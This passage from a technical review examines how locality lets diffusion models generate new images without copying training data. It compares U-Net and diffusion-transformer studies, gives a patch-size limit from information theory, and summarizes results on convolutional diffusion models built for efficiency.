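| Another U-Net with different starting weights | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

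Among the formulas, the one using regions from the data gave the best match, and adding equivariance did not improve it. A second trained U-Net still matched much better, especially on digits. The filter uses only correlations between pairs of pixels and assumes the same regions for every image.

Kamb and Ganguli's method scored far lower in Lukoianov and colleagues' tests than in their own. The two studies used different U-Nets, and Lukoianov and colleagues generated images in 10 steps, while Kamb and Ganguli's higher scores came from networks run for 150 steps. Using fewer steps can lower the score: the U-Net's match on CIFAR-10 dropped from 0.90 to 0.82 when Kamb and Ganguli ran it for 20 steps. The scores in the two tables are therefore not directly comparable.

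The two accounts are partly compatible. Lukoianov and colleagues' best formula still creates new images by letting different pixels follow different training images, as Kamb and Ganguli proposed, but the accounts differ on where the regions come from. A DiT becomes local, and a U-Net learns the W, because of the data. A ResNet and a U-Net trained on the same images generate different faces because their architectures differ. In their revised abstract, Lukoianov and colleagues accept that architecture affects image quality but see its main role as capturing locality already present in the data.

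Wang and Pehlevan proved that in linear denoisers, weight sharing with image-wide filters speeds up learning but preserves learning's bias toward high-variance patterns, while local filters change that bias.

### How large a patch can be without copying

Whatever its source, locality prevents copying only if the patches are small enough. Hunt and colleagues derived a limit from information theory. A local denoiser starts to copy when a noisy patch carries enough information to identify one training image among $n$, which takes $\ln n$ units of information. At high noise, each pixel contributes an amount proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, so a patch of $L \times L$ pixels reaches the limit when

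$$\frac{L^2}{\sigma^2} \approx \ln n, \qquad \text{or} \qquad L \approx \sigma\sqrt{\ln n},$$

up to a constant factor. Doubling a training set of 50,000 images raises this limit by only 3%.

Good denoising also requires patches large enough to include the useful correlations. For natural images, the required size grows as $\sigma^{1.05}$ to $\sigma^{1.18}$, nearly the same rate as the limit. On three image datasets, the required size was generally close to the limit. The statistics of photographs thus allow a local denoiser to work well without copying.

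### Diffusion transformers without built-in locality

*On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies DiTs that have no built-in locality and treat every pixel of a 32×32 image as a separate token.

A DiT and a U-Net that used equal computation both had a small gap between how well they removed noise from training images and from new ones when trained on 100,000 images. With 1,000 or 10,000 training images, the DiT's gap was smaller than the U-Net's, so convolution is not necessary for generalization in this sense.

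The DiT's attention became more local as the training set grew. After training on 10 images, all output positions attended to much the same input positions, whereas after 100,000 each attended mainly to its neighbours. An and colleagues tested whether locality contributes to generalization by restricting some of the 12 attention layers to small windows. The table gives the FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

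| Layers with local attention | Faces, 10,000 images | Faces, 100,000 | ImageNet, 10,000 images | ImageNet, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 2.6 | 52.6 | 17.3 |
| First six, windows 3 to 13 pixels wide | 8.5 | 2.5 | 43.9 | 18.1 |
| Last six, same windows | 18.1 | 2.4 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| First nine, windows 3 to 7 pixels wide | 7.2 | 3.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |

Local windows in the early layers narrowed the gap between performance on training images and on new ones, and improved the generated images when data were scarce. With 100,000 images, the strongest restriction made the results worse. A DiT can therefore learn useful locality from enough images, and building it in helps mainly when there are too few. Restricting the last six layers made results worse on the smaller training sets, so the position of the windows also matters.

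### Convolution for cheaper image generation

In *DiCo*, Ai, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that global attention in trained DiTs was often redundant and mainly captured local patterns, so convolution might do the same work with less computation. Their purely convolutional model outperformed earlier diffusion models on ImageNet in both image quality and speed.

Kwon, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Reviving ConvNeXt for Efficient Convolutional Diffusion Models*, adapted ConvNeXt, the modern CNN from the classification comparisons, for diffusion. Their largest model, FCDM-XL, performed comparably to DiT-XL/2, a large diffusion transformer, with half as many operations. It also needed 7 times fewer training steps at 256×256 resolution and 7.5 times fewer at 512×512. If both models process the same number of images per step, FCDM-XL needs about 14 or 15 times fewer total training operations.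 It can be trained on four graphics processors.

These savings are in the computation needed to reach a given image quality, not in the number of training images needed to avoid copying. Testing generalization would require training both models on smaller and smaller datasets and comparing their outputs with the training images. Lower computation and better generalization need not occur together. In An and colleagues' experiments, local attention improved image quality with 10,000 training images but improved it little or not at all with 100,000, although it reduces computation at any dataset size.
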